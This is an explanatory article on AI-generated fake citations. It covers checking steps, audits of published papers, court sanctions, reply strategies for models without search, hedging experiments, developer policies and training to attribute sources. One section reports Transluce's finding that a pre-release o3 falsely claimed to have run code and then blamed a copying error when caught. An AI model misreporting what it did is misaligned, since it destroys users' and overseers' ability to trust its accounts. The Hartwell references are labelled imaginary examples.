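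A direct test could use the napping answer. One group would see it with no reference, another with a web link, and a third with Hartwell's paper as a written reference. The experimenter would ask everyone whether the assistant had looked anything up before answering. Those who saw a source would also say whether they thought it existed, whether it supported the sentence, and whether the assistant had opened it. If half of the people who saw no reference thought the assistant had looked something up, about 390 people per group would give a good chance of detecting a rise to 60%.

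A second stage could measure how much people rely on the sentence and whether they check it. The sentence would be false for half of each group, and people could search the web, which neither Kim and colleagues nor Sohn and colleagues allowed. Another group could see the written reference with a statement that the assistant did not search. This would show whether the statement changes what readers believe about the source or only how much they trust the answer.

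## Checking references and what gets past readers

Checking a reference properly takes five steps. The first three need only a search engine, while the last two need the paper itself.

1. Search for the exact title, in quotation marks, in Google Scholar or an index for the subject, such as PubMed.
2. Open the identifier and compare the title on that page with the title in the reference.
3. Compare the full author list, along with the journal and year.
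4. Get the paper and find the passage about the claim.
5. Judge whether the passage supports the claim as written.

Suppose the assistant has cited Hartwell's paper to support its claim that a short afternoon nap improves word recall in people over 65. The table lists five possible faults and the first step that would reveal each one.

| What is actually the case | What the reader sees | Step |
|---|---|---|
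| Hartwell and the journal are real, but nobody wrote this paper | No search finds the title | 1 |
| The paper exists, but the DOI belongs to another article | The DOI opens a page about sleeping pills | 2 |
| The DOI works, but Hartwell had different co-authors | The publisher's page lists Hartwell, Moreau and Tanaka | 3 |
| Every detail is right, but Hartwell tested only reaction times | The paper never mentions word recall | 4 |
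| Nappers recalled more words, but they had chosen for themselves whether to nap | The passage reports a link between napping and recall, which may have another cause | 5 |

Someone who stopped after the second step would accept three of these five references.

### When a title search misleads

A failed search doesn't quite prove that a paper doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues came across a reference to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", and searches of Google Scholar and the computer science index DBLP returned nothing. After a longer search they found the real paper, which has the same authors and venue but a much longer title. A second search with a few distinctive words and the first author's name is therefore worthwhile.

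If that fails too, the reader can look at the contents page of the journal issue or conference. Xu and colleagues went through the complete proceedings of the 2021 conference where "Heimdallr" had supposedly appeared, and the paper wasn't there.

A successful search can also mislead, because Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Xu and colleagues found such an entry for a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips. Several papers cite it, but no index or publisher has the article, and the volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. A search result is good evidence only if it leads to the paper itself or to the publisher's record of it.

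Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe a slightly different order. Journalists at *Nature* who checked suspicious references tried the link or DOI first, then searched the web, then looked in the journal's archives. Starting with the title seems better for references from language models, which often give a real paper the wrong identifier. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a 2024 test in which only 16% to 20% of the DOIs on references to real papers were accurate. A reader who gave up at a dead DOI would have discarded many real papers. A dead web address may also have worked once, and an archive such as the Wayback Machine can show whether it did.

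References should be checked after the last edit. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Maxim Topaz, who led the 26-model test, describes using an AI chat tool to polish a commentary. Topaz knew that such tools invent references and checked them all, but missed a false one that the tool had added, which a journal editor later queried.

### Why familiar details prove little

Naddaf and Quill examine one AI-generated reference, which credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The article doesn't exist, and the DOI doesn't resolve. But the first author has published on that subject and has published with the other two. The volume and pages are plausible for the year, and the DOI begins like others from the journal.

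A detail is evidence that a reference is real only if it is more common in real references than in invented ones. Zhao and colleagues audited scientific papers and found that author names in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher's profile, so a name that matches nobody is somewhat suspicious. But when the names did match, they belonged to researchers with 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references, and readers are more likely to recognise those names.

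Supposed authors are often best placed to notice an invented reference, though most presumably never hear of it. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, got an alert that a dental journal had cited a paper of his that he didn't recognise. The title resembled that of a 2021 preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI didn't lead to the preprint. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes another case, in which the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* contacted the scholar Sarah Richardson about an invented citation involving her work.

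A working identifier is also weak evidence on its own, since most of the DOIs on invented references in Linardon's test led to real but unrelated articles.

### What automated checkers miss and wrongly flag

A program can quickly carry out the first three steps for a whole reference list. But invented references are still rare in published papers, so many of the program's flags will be false alarms.

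Xu and colleagues ran their checker on 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month looking these up and found that 1,301 were real works and 490 were websites, blogs or other non-academic sources. Only the other 739, or 29%, were invalid. Of those, 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with serious errors.

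Some real references look suspicious because of how people and databases record them. Naddaf and Quill describe an analysis that *Nature* did with Grounded AI, which sells a reference checker. Journalists examined the 100 publications that the checker had ranked as most suspicious out of more than 4,000. In 65 of them, they found at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. In 22 the references were genuine, and the other 13 cases remained unclear. The checker had sometimes failed to recognise a journal's reference style. References without a DOI are also harder to match, and some of the unclear cases cited regional journals in languages other than English.

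The invented references that a checker misses are harder to count. Xu and colleagues looked up 400 references that their program had accepted and found no invalid ones, but a sample of 400 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%. At that rate, the program would miss about 16,500 in 2.2 million references, 22 times as many as the team found.

Repetition makes invented references harder to catch. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. This is reasonable for an old book that no index covers, but an invented paper also passes once enough authors have copied the citation. The team found that entries known only from reference lists have multiplied since 2024.

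Checkers of this kind can't catch misattributions either, and language models did badly when Xu and colleagues asked them to judge references. A flag is best used to decide which references to check by hand first.

### Two audits with very different rates

Topaz also led an audit of published biomedical papers, which appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered the open-access part of PubMed Central, a US government archive of full-text articles, from January 2023 to February 2026. Retraction Watch gives the main result as the share of papers with at least one invented reference:

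| Period | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

That is roughly a tenfold rise since 2023. The more widely reported figure of twelvefold counts invented references instead of papers.

The team found 4,046 invented references among the 97.1 million it checked, or about one in 24,000, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

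Zhao and colleagues looked at PubMed Central too, along with three collections of preprints: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). They estimated how many references were invented in August 2025:

| Collection | Share of references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
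| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |

The data stop in August, but if the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

The PubMed Central figure of 0.27%, or one in 370, is about 65 times the rate in the *Lancet* audit. Timing explains part of the gap, because the *Lancet* average includes 2023, when invented references were rare. By the end of 2025, the rate in that audit was 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.013% of references, and the PubMed Central figure is still about 20 times as high.

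Both teams looked for titles that match no real work, so differences in definition can't explain much of the remaining gap. But they checked different sets of references. As Practical Neurology notes, the *Lancet* audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers. It checked 97.1 million of about 126 million references. Invented references seem less likely than real ones to have a PubMed identifier, so the excluded 23% probably had a higher rate of invented references. A rate of about 1.1% in that group would explain the whole gap, which is plausible.

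The teams also counted differently. Topaz's team judged references one by one. Their system compared each reference with the record for its identifier, filtered out likely false alarms, and called a reference invented only if the title was missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They had good reason to be strict, since wrongly flagging just one real reference in 10,000 would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of invented references they reported. They estimated that 91% of their final flags were correct, but did not estimate how many invented references the filters had removed.

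Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references were invented overall, without deciding which individual ones were. Even before ChatGPT, some references failed to match anything because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes, and the share was fairly steady until late 2022. They used that share as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. This method can count inventions that a strict filter would discard, but it also counts anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022, such as a chatbot rewording the title of a real paper. Indexes may also have had less time to add the recent works that 2025 papers cite, although the final search of Google Scholar should have found many of those.

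The *Lancet* figure is probably best treated as a minimum. *Nature*'s analysis also suggests this, as it found 65 affected publications among about 4,000, or 1.6%, around seven times the *Lancet* share for 2025. The two samples aren't equivalent, because *Nature*'s covered all subjects and included books and conference papers. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate from *Nature*'s sample to more than 110,000 affected publications in 2025.

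At the conferences that Xu and colleagues studied, 1.61% of papers in 2025 had at least one invalid reference, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. Papers contained untraceable and badly garbled references before chatbots could have written them, and more than half of the 2025 rate might have occurred without them.

Future audits may find fewer invented references. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers found almost none from the newest models. But several models from early 2026 still invented many in the 26-model test without search, and papers written with older tools will keep appearing for some time.

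### A few bad references per paper

In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers (91%) had only one or two invented references. Zhao and colleagues also found that many papers had a small number of invented references and few had mostly invented ones. This makes spot checks unreliable. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, a reader who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it.

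In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the *Lancet* team checked were invented. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists. Review articles had more invented references than other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 against 10.6. Reviews usually cite more works, which could explain some of the difference.

A journal's prestige doesn't help readers much either. Zhao and colleagues found lower rates of invented references in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and higher rates in the least influential tenth, but no clear trend in between. Papers with more authors had fewer invented references. Large teams may be more likely to notice one, or they may use AI differently.

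Moderators and reviewers catch some invented references. On arXiv, volunteers and automated tools screen submissions, though not specifically for bad references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that their rate of invented references was 4.5 times that of accepted ones, but they estimate that 78.8% of invented references still got through.

They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. The comparison includes only papers that journals accepted, so it leaves out any that editors rejected because of their references, and journals may catch more than 15%. Grounded AI's chief executive told *Nature* that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work. This suggests that editors stop many of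 them, though the company sells to publishers and has a commercial interest in the claim.

### What researchers say they check

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers in fields such as AI and computer security, and their headline figures are easy to misread. They received 97 responses and excluded three for inconsistent answers. The percentages come from different groups and rather specific questions:

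| Headline figure | What the survey asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 87% always verify AI references | Do you check a perfect-looking reference from an AI tool against an outside source? | 65 of 75 AI users said they always do |
| 42% copy entries unchecked | Have you ever copied a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking it? | 26 of 94 said rarely and 13 said often |
| 77% of reviewers don't check thoroughly | Do you explicitly check the references when reviewing? | 18 of 30 reviewers skim them and 5 don't check |

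BibTeX is a file format for reference details. Most respondents got those details from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, so someone could look up every AI suggestion there and then copy the entry without reading it. The first two answers are therefore compatible. (A separate 87% in the paper is the share of respondents who use AI tools at all.)

Some errors spread because people copy citation entries without checking them. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cited a paper on a method called AugMix under the same wrong title. They traced the error to the cite button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Google Scholar listed 220 citations under the wrong title.

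The reviewers' other answers suggest that few of them would notice an invented reference. Only two of the 30 frequently clicked on DOI links in the papers they reviewed, and 15 did so rarely or never. When they looked at references, they were mostly checking whether important work was missing. Twenty-four had never suspected that a submission contained fake references.

Authors may check whether a paper exists more often than they check its contents. Of 84 respondents, 48 said they always check that a cited paper contains the claim, and 38 would cite a paper based on its title or abstract if they couldn't get the full text.

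The survey is small, and its respondents chose to take part after seeing a link on social media or getting one of 300 emails. People also tend to overstate their diligence, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They write in the discussion section that participants who used AI inserted more invalid citations, but a questionnaire about habits can't establish that.

### Courts and public reports

In court, opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case cited in a brief. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case after a lawyer filed documents with false AI-generated citations. The judge then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

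Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a milder outcome in Delaware. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third, acting as local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway.

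Reports from governments and consultancies don't usually face an opponent or a peer reviewer before publication. Zhao and colleagues cite a *Science* article about Trump administration officials playing down fake citations in a prominent US government report on children's health. In June 2026, Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI* described numerous AI hallucinations in a report by the consultancy KPMG. Hale also relays a warning from GPTZero, which sells tools for finding invented citations, that such citations are on the rise.

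### Penalties for authors

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Research Information reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that each author "takes full responsibility" for a paper's contents, however the authors produced them. The ban applies to everyone on the author list, with no exception for someone in the position of the Delaware local counsel. After the year, arXiv will accept new work from those authors only if a reputable outlet has accepted it first, according to Economist Writing Every Day.

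Enforcing the ban could be difficult. The policy requires "incontrovertible evidence", and research integrity experts warned in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that policing it at scale may be impossible. Moderators also have to rule out innocent explanations. The wrong AugMix title, for example, belongs to no real paper, but the authors who cited it had copied it from a website's button. Moderators also have more papers to check, since submissions doubled in two years before arXiv began limiting them in October 2026, as Gault (2026) reports. The limit is a response to that volume and not a penalty for bad references.

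Conferences and journals vary in how strictly they treat invented references. For the 2026 ICLR conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references, and the organisers rejected those confirmed to have invented references but didn't say how many there were. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references, and doesn't allow resubmission. Springer Nature says it withdraws submissions with invented references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the conclusions aren't affected.

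Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the published papers with fake citations when the *Lancet* team did its audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

### How the references got there

An audit starts with a bad reference and rarely shows what produced it, including whether the author's AI tool could search. Some of the references in these audits may therefore not be citations from memory. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the sharp rise from mid-2024 may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which came well after chatbots became popular for writing.

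Topaz's team has a simpler explanation. Journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, so papers written with the help of chatbots in 2023 would have started to appear around mid-2024. That could explain some of the rise in journals, but not the rise on arXiv, where papers appear soon after submission and the steepest increase also began in mid-2024. Growing use of chatbots could have produced the same pattern without any change in how they find references. Paper mills may also have contributed. The *Lancet* team found 11 papers from 2025 in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and together contained 15 invented references.

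The records also don't show whether an author found an invented reference convincing or never looked at it. In laboratory experiments most people didn't open the sources, but a researcher with a reputation to protect might behave differently. Some authors didn't ask for a reference at all. Naddaf and Quill point out that someone who uses a chatbot only to format a bibliography may not realise that it has reworded titles, changed DOIs or added works. An author's own account may not make clear what happened either. Brett Duane, a co-author of the dental paper that miscited Cabanac, said the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had independently verified them all. Duane called the faulty one "a corrupted citation" that had got in by accident during drafting.

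### Whether one bad reference discredits a paper

Duane also said that the error didn't affect the paper's conclusions, and the journal corrected the reference without retracting the paper. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, says the publisher will correct a paper if its authors can document how the error happened, for instance through a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. But he says such references more often reflect wider problems with the content.

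Cabanac is stricter and compares a paper with invented references to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts". The comparison fits some papers better than others. The results may not depend on a false reference in the introduction, and such a reference doesn't make the authors' own measurements less accurate. But it does show that nobody checked that reference properly, which is a good reason to check the others and look more closely at the rest of the paper.

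The argument for leniency is weakest when the references are the evidence. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics, and the bioethicist David Resnik argue that invented references in a review amount to fabricated data if they directly support its findings. If a review of ten napping trials included Hartwell's imaginary one, the reviewers would have to remove the trial and recalculate the result, not just correct the reference list.

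## Deciding what a model should say when it cannot look a source up

A model without search can do more than supply a reference or refuse. Suppose a user asks whether any study shows that naps improve memory in old age. Here are five possible replies, with imaginary people and papers.

### Five replies to one request

The model can decline:

> I can't search in this conversation, and I don't remember any study of this well enough to give you a reference.

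If the model gives no reference, nobody can copy an invented one into a report. This suits a topic that the model knows poorly and a user for whom a mistake would have serious consequences. But the user also misses any real paper the model could have named, and some users will take the missing source as a sign that the answer is wrong.

It can write out full references and add a warning:

> I can't search, so I wrote these two citations from memory, and one or both may not exist. I suggest looking up each one before you use it. Hartwell J, Osei M, Lindqvist P. Afternoon napping and word recall in older adults. *Sleep and Ageing Quarterly*. 2016;12(3):201–209. Moreau C, Tanaka H. Daytime sleep and memory after 65. *Annals of Rest*. 2019;7(1):14–32.

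Someone who follows the advice and checks the references may get more from this reply than from any other that relies on memory, because searching for a title takes seconds and even a garbled reference can lead to the real paper. The reply is risky for everyone else. The warning doesn't indicate which reference is doubtful, and it is lost when the user pastes the references into a document, so a colleague who receives that document has no reason to suspect them.

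A more selective model would give only what it is confident of:

> One study I'm confident about is "Afternoon napping and word recall in older adults" by Hartwell and colleagues (2016). I'm working from memory and haven't checked it. I've left out others that I remember less clearly.

This works best for famous papers. It also leaves out the volume, pages and DOI, which the reader can find from the title. But a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a reference is real. If the model cites an invented paper, the word "confident" makes it more convincing than it would be under a general warning.

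The fourth reply offers a lead instead of a reference:

> I can't give you a reliable reference, but I think J. Hartwell has published on this. You could search PubMed for "daytime napping", "episodic memory" and "older adults".

Models are good at turning a layperson's question into the terms that researchers use. The user still has to do the searching, but a bad search term wastes only a minute or so and leaves no false reference behind. It is safer to leave out researchers' names, because a name could be wrong and the user may then spend time looking through the work of someone who has never studied the topic.

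Finally, the model can suggest a search:

> I can't search right now. If you turn on web search and ask again, I can look for trials and link to them.

Web search gives the user pages to open, and it can find papers published after the model's training. But some employers block it, and some apps don't offer it. The model may also be wrong about which buttons the product has. If the model can start a search itself, it should usually do so without asking.

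A model can combine these replies, for example by giving search terms and also suggesting a search.

### When a reference is worth the risk

A simple rule can help to choose between giving a reference and declining. Let *b* be the benefit of a correct reference to the reader and *c* the cost of an invented one, both compared with getting no reference. If the chance that the reference is right is *p*, giving it has an expected value of *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is positive when:

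$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If an invented reference does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should give a reference only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If an invented reference does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. This threshold works like the confidence target in the grading scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, with the ratio of harm to good, *c*/*b*, as the penalty for a wrong answer.

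Suppose a casual reader wants something to read about naps, and a correct reference saves ten minutes of searching while an invented one wastes five. Giving a reference then saves time on average if the chance that it is correct is above 5/15, or 33%. GPT-5.5 supplied a verifiable reference in 76% of its responses to biomedical passages, and would be well above this threshold if it did as well here.

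For a lawyer preparing a court filing, a correct case saves an hour of research, worth $300. An invented one costs $25 of the lawyer's time to look up, and another $39,000 if it gets into the filing, which is about what the lawyer in New York had to pay. If the lawyer catches nine out of ten invented cases, the expected cost of each one is $25 + 0.1 × $39,000 = $3,925. The threshold is 3,925/(3,925 + 300), or 93%.

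If the lawyer always caught invented cases, the threshold would fall to 25/325, or 8%, which is lower than the casual reader's. So the threshold depends at least as much on whether someone will check the citation as on the stakes, and the model usually can't tell whether anyone will. The lawyer also needs a case that supports the argument, so *p* has to be the chance that the case exists and supports it.

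The rule changes if the model has something better to offer than silence. If a lead or a search would be worth *v* to the reader, a full reference has to beat that:

$$p > \frac{c+v}{b+c}$$

If good search terms would save the casual reader four of the ten minutes, the threshold rises from 33% to 60%. If the model could search and save the reader nine minutes, the threshold rises to 93%. A reference from memory is therefore rarely the best choice when search is available.

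The rule also applies to each reference separately, which doesn't suit a court. Ten cases that each have a 95% chance of being right would all pass the lawyer's threshold. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%, and one invented case could cause most of the harm that several would.

In practice, the hardest part is estimating *p*. A model's stated confidence is unreliable, so asking it whether it is 93% sure would achieve little. The rule is more useful to a developer, who can measure how often a model is right about a kind of request and set a policy for all such requests.

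A warning can lower the threshold by making readers more careful. If it led the lawyer to catch 95% of invented cases instead of 90%, the expected cost would fall to $1,975 and the threshold to 87%.

### Whether warnings make readers more careful

The best evidence on hedged answers comes from Kim, Liao and colleagues' *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). In September 2023, they asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could use any other source.

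| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly on either measure, so this is only weak evidence that first-person wording works better.

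The results look different when the comparison is between hedged and unhedged answers within each group. This table shows how often people answered correctly:

| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Here the impersonal hedge had the larger effects, both good and bad. The first-person hedge may have worked partly by making people warier of the system's other answers. When the system was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough.

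The researchers added hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was more likely to be wrong. Based on the figures in the second table, a first-person hedge on every answer would help overall only if more than about 26% of the answers were wrong, and an impersonal hedge only if more than about 43% were. A blanket warning could do more harm than good if the model is usually right, and a warning on only the doubtful answers should do better.

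Hedges also encouraged some checking. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, but they didn't click on the links significantly more often. They were less keen to use the system again than people who saw no hedges (2.91 against 3.25 out of 5), which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such warnings. A few participants thought the hedges were meant to protect the system's credibility or avoid liability.

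Li and Aral tested a visual warning in their experiment on AI search. One group of 817 people saw answers with coloured highlighting. Green meant Google had found similar content, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered the trust score by 0.157 points out of 7.

In their abstract, Li and Aral write that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is "high or low". The experiment can't show that, because no answer had only green highlighting. Answers with only orange scored 0.338 points lower than answers with both colours. If people saw about equal numbers of each, the answers with both colours scored almost the same as answers with no highlighting. Nearly all of the drop in trust would then come from the orange-only answers, which is what a designer would want from a warning.

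Lower trust didn't lead to closer reading. People who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw plain text. But the researchers had removed the references from these answers, so readers had no sources to open.

In the Seoul pilot by Sohn and colleagues, the six participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. The hedge reduced adoption from 63% to 57% when the source matched the answer and from 60% to 50% when it didn't. The team thinks this suggests that hedges reduce adoption mainly when the source doesn't match the answer. But each condition had 60 answers, so the drops were four and six answers, and the interpretation rests on a difference of two answers.

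None of the three experiments tested a list of references. The medical answers contained links, the highlighted answers had no sources, and the pilot used one working link per answer. A warning might work better above a list of papers, because looking up a title is much easier than researching a medical question. It might also work less well, because readers who see a complete reference may assume somebody has already looked it up.

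### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, including avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That clarification matters when a user asks for "the famous Hartwell study" and no such study exists.

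Instructions can override some of these rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the rules against lying and factual errors as ones users can override, and expressing uncertainty as a guideline, which is even easier to override. A novelist could therefore ask for an imaginary reference. If a student asks for real references "with no caveats", the model could drop the warning, but it should still avoid factual errors, so it would make sense to give fewer references.

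Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty, to be honest about what it did and didn't do, and to avoid creating false impressions, including through technically true statements. A bare reference could break that standard even if every detail is right, because readers may assume that the model consulted the paper.

Anthropic published the system prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2024. In it, the company told the model to add a warning whenever it cited an article, paper or book. Claude had to say that it had no search or database access and might hallucinate citations, and that the user should double-check them. This warning is the second of the five replies.

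By February 2025, the prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was closer to the fourth. On niche topics, Anthropic told the model to share what it knew but avoid citing particular works, and to explain that it couldn't provide citations without search. That change seems sensible for obscure subjects, where models invent the most and readers would depend most on a warning. The same rule would be too strict for citing a standard textbook.

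### False claims to have checked

A user who gets a doubtful reference may ask the model to check it. Without search, the model can't, but it may claim that it has.

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, sometimes on its own laptop. In one conversation, it gave a large number and claimed to have tested that it was prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake. Transluce suggested that one cause might be the removal of the model's private reasoning between turns, which would leave it without a record of how it had produced its earlier answer.

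When a model says "I checked the DOI", it is making the same kind of claim that Transluce tested, though Transluce was not testing citations. A developer can guard against false claims of this kind by showing the software's own search record beside the answer.

A link in an answer from a search product also implies that the search found the page. In 2026, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested this indirectly by looking up dead links in the Wayback Machine. Search indexes include some pages that have since disappeared, so a product that cites what it finds should produce some dead links to pages that once existed. About 60% of the dead links from two Claude models had an archived copy, but none of the roughly 110 from four OpenAI models did. The researchers think the OpenAI models' links may not have come from search results,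 though they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm it.

### Training a model to name its sources

A model might give better references from memory if its training taught it where each fact came from.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a small model in two stages to cite its training documents. They first trained it on 100,000 short documents about fictitious people. Each document had a code made from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then used half of the documents to train the model to answer questions and give the code of the document that contained the answer. They tested it with questions about the other half, which it had seen only in the first stage.

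The model answered 88.8% of these questions correctly. When its answer was right, its first choice of code was right 47.3% of the time, so it got both right for about 42% of questions.

To get this result, the team had to insert the code after every sentence. When they put it only at the end of each document, the model linked the code to the whole text and usually couldn't supply it for a single fact. It did much better if it first recited the rest of the document. With random eight-digit codes, the result fell from 47.3% to 39.8%, which fits the trouble models have with PubMed numbers and the ends of DOIs.

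In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved on to real text from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific papers, along with some newly written fictional documents, and used titles instead of codes. Adding the title to the end of each passage barely worked. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of the citations from a 7-billion-parameter model named the expected paper. This rose to 32.6% after the team generated practice questions in two directions, from a title to the facts in the document and from facts to the title.

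GPT-4.1, which had no such training, also answered some questions. Its answers about scientific papers scored 93.0% for accuracy, but none of its citations named the expected paper. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4.1 could choose any title, while the trained models could choose only from the collection. A paper other than the expected one might also have supported the answer. Even so, the result is a clear example of how a model can learn a finding without learning which paper reported it.

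More exposure to the same text didn't fix this. In one experiment, extra repetition raised the share of documents the model could name after seeing their full text from 27.0% to 74.6%, but the share of answers for which it named the right document fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the practice questions, these shares were 95.2% and 54.2%.

Both teams allowed their trained models to cite only codes or titles from the training collection, so the models could not invent sources. Every wrong citation therefore names a real document that doesn't support the claim, and a reader can discover this only by reading the document. If a model cites the wrong paper two times out of three, these errors could be worse for a hurried reader than invented titles, which a quick search would expose.

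The method also takes a lot of computing power. The practice material for Huang and colleagues was about seven times as long as the original text. Results were still improving at 16 times, so a developer with more computing power could probably improve them further. The researchers found that citations from memory were most useful when search worked badly, and that combining them with search generally gave the best results.

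### Invented links with search on

Search is the most practical remedy for invented citations, but it doesn't eliminate them. In the 2026 study of dead links, 4.8% of the web addresses from eight models with ordinary search had probably never existed. The figure was 10.7% for two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report.

Google's agent averaged 113 links per report and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's averaged 41 and invented 3.5%, or between one and two. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine had no copy, so these counts may include some real pages that nobody archived.

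In a separate test of three newer models, the share of links that didn't work also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. These figures include links to pages that once existed.

If these rates applied to the lawyer's cases, a product that invented 4.8% of them would just pass the 93% threshold. But the 4.8% covers only sources that don't exist. Seo and colleagues found that search products misrepresented about 30% of the pages they cited, and a product with that error rate would fail.

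Software can easily catch dead links. The researchers wrote a short program that tests whether an address works and, if it doesn't, whether an archived copy exists. When three models could use it while answering, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were still invented, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6%, since every invented link should also be dead. For another 10% to 20% of the models' links, the program couldn't tell whether the address worked, often because the website blocked automated visits or required payment.

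The tool helped only if the model acted on the results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, ran the checks but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead. A developer could avoid this by having the software, rather than the model, delete flagged links.
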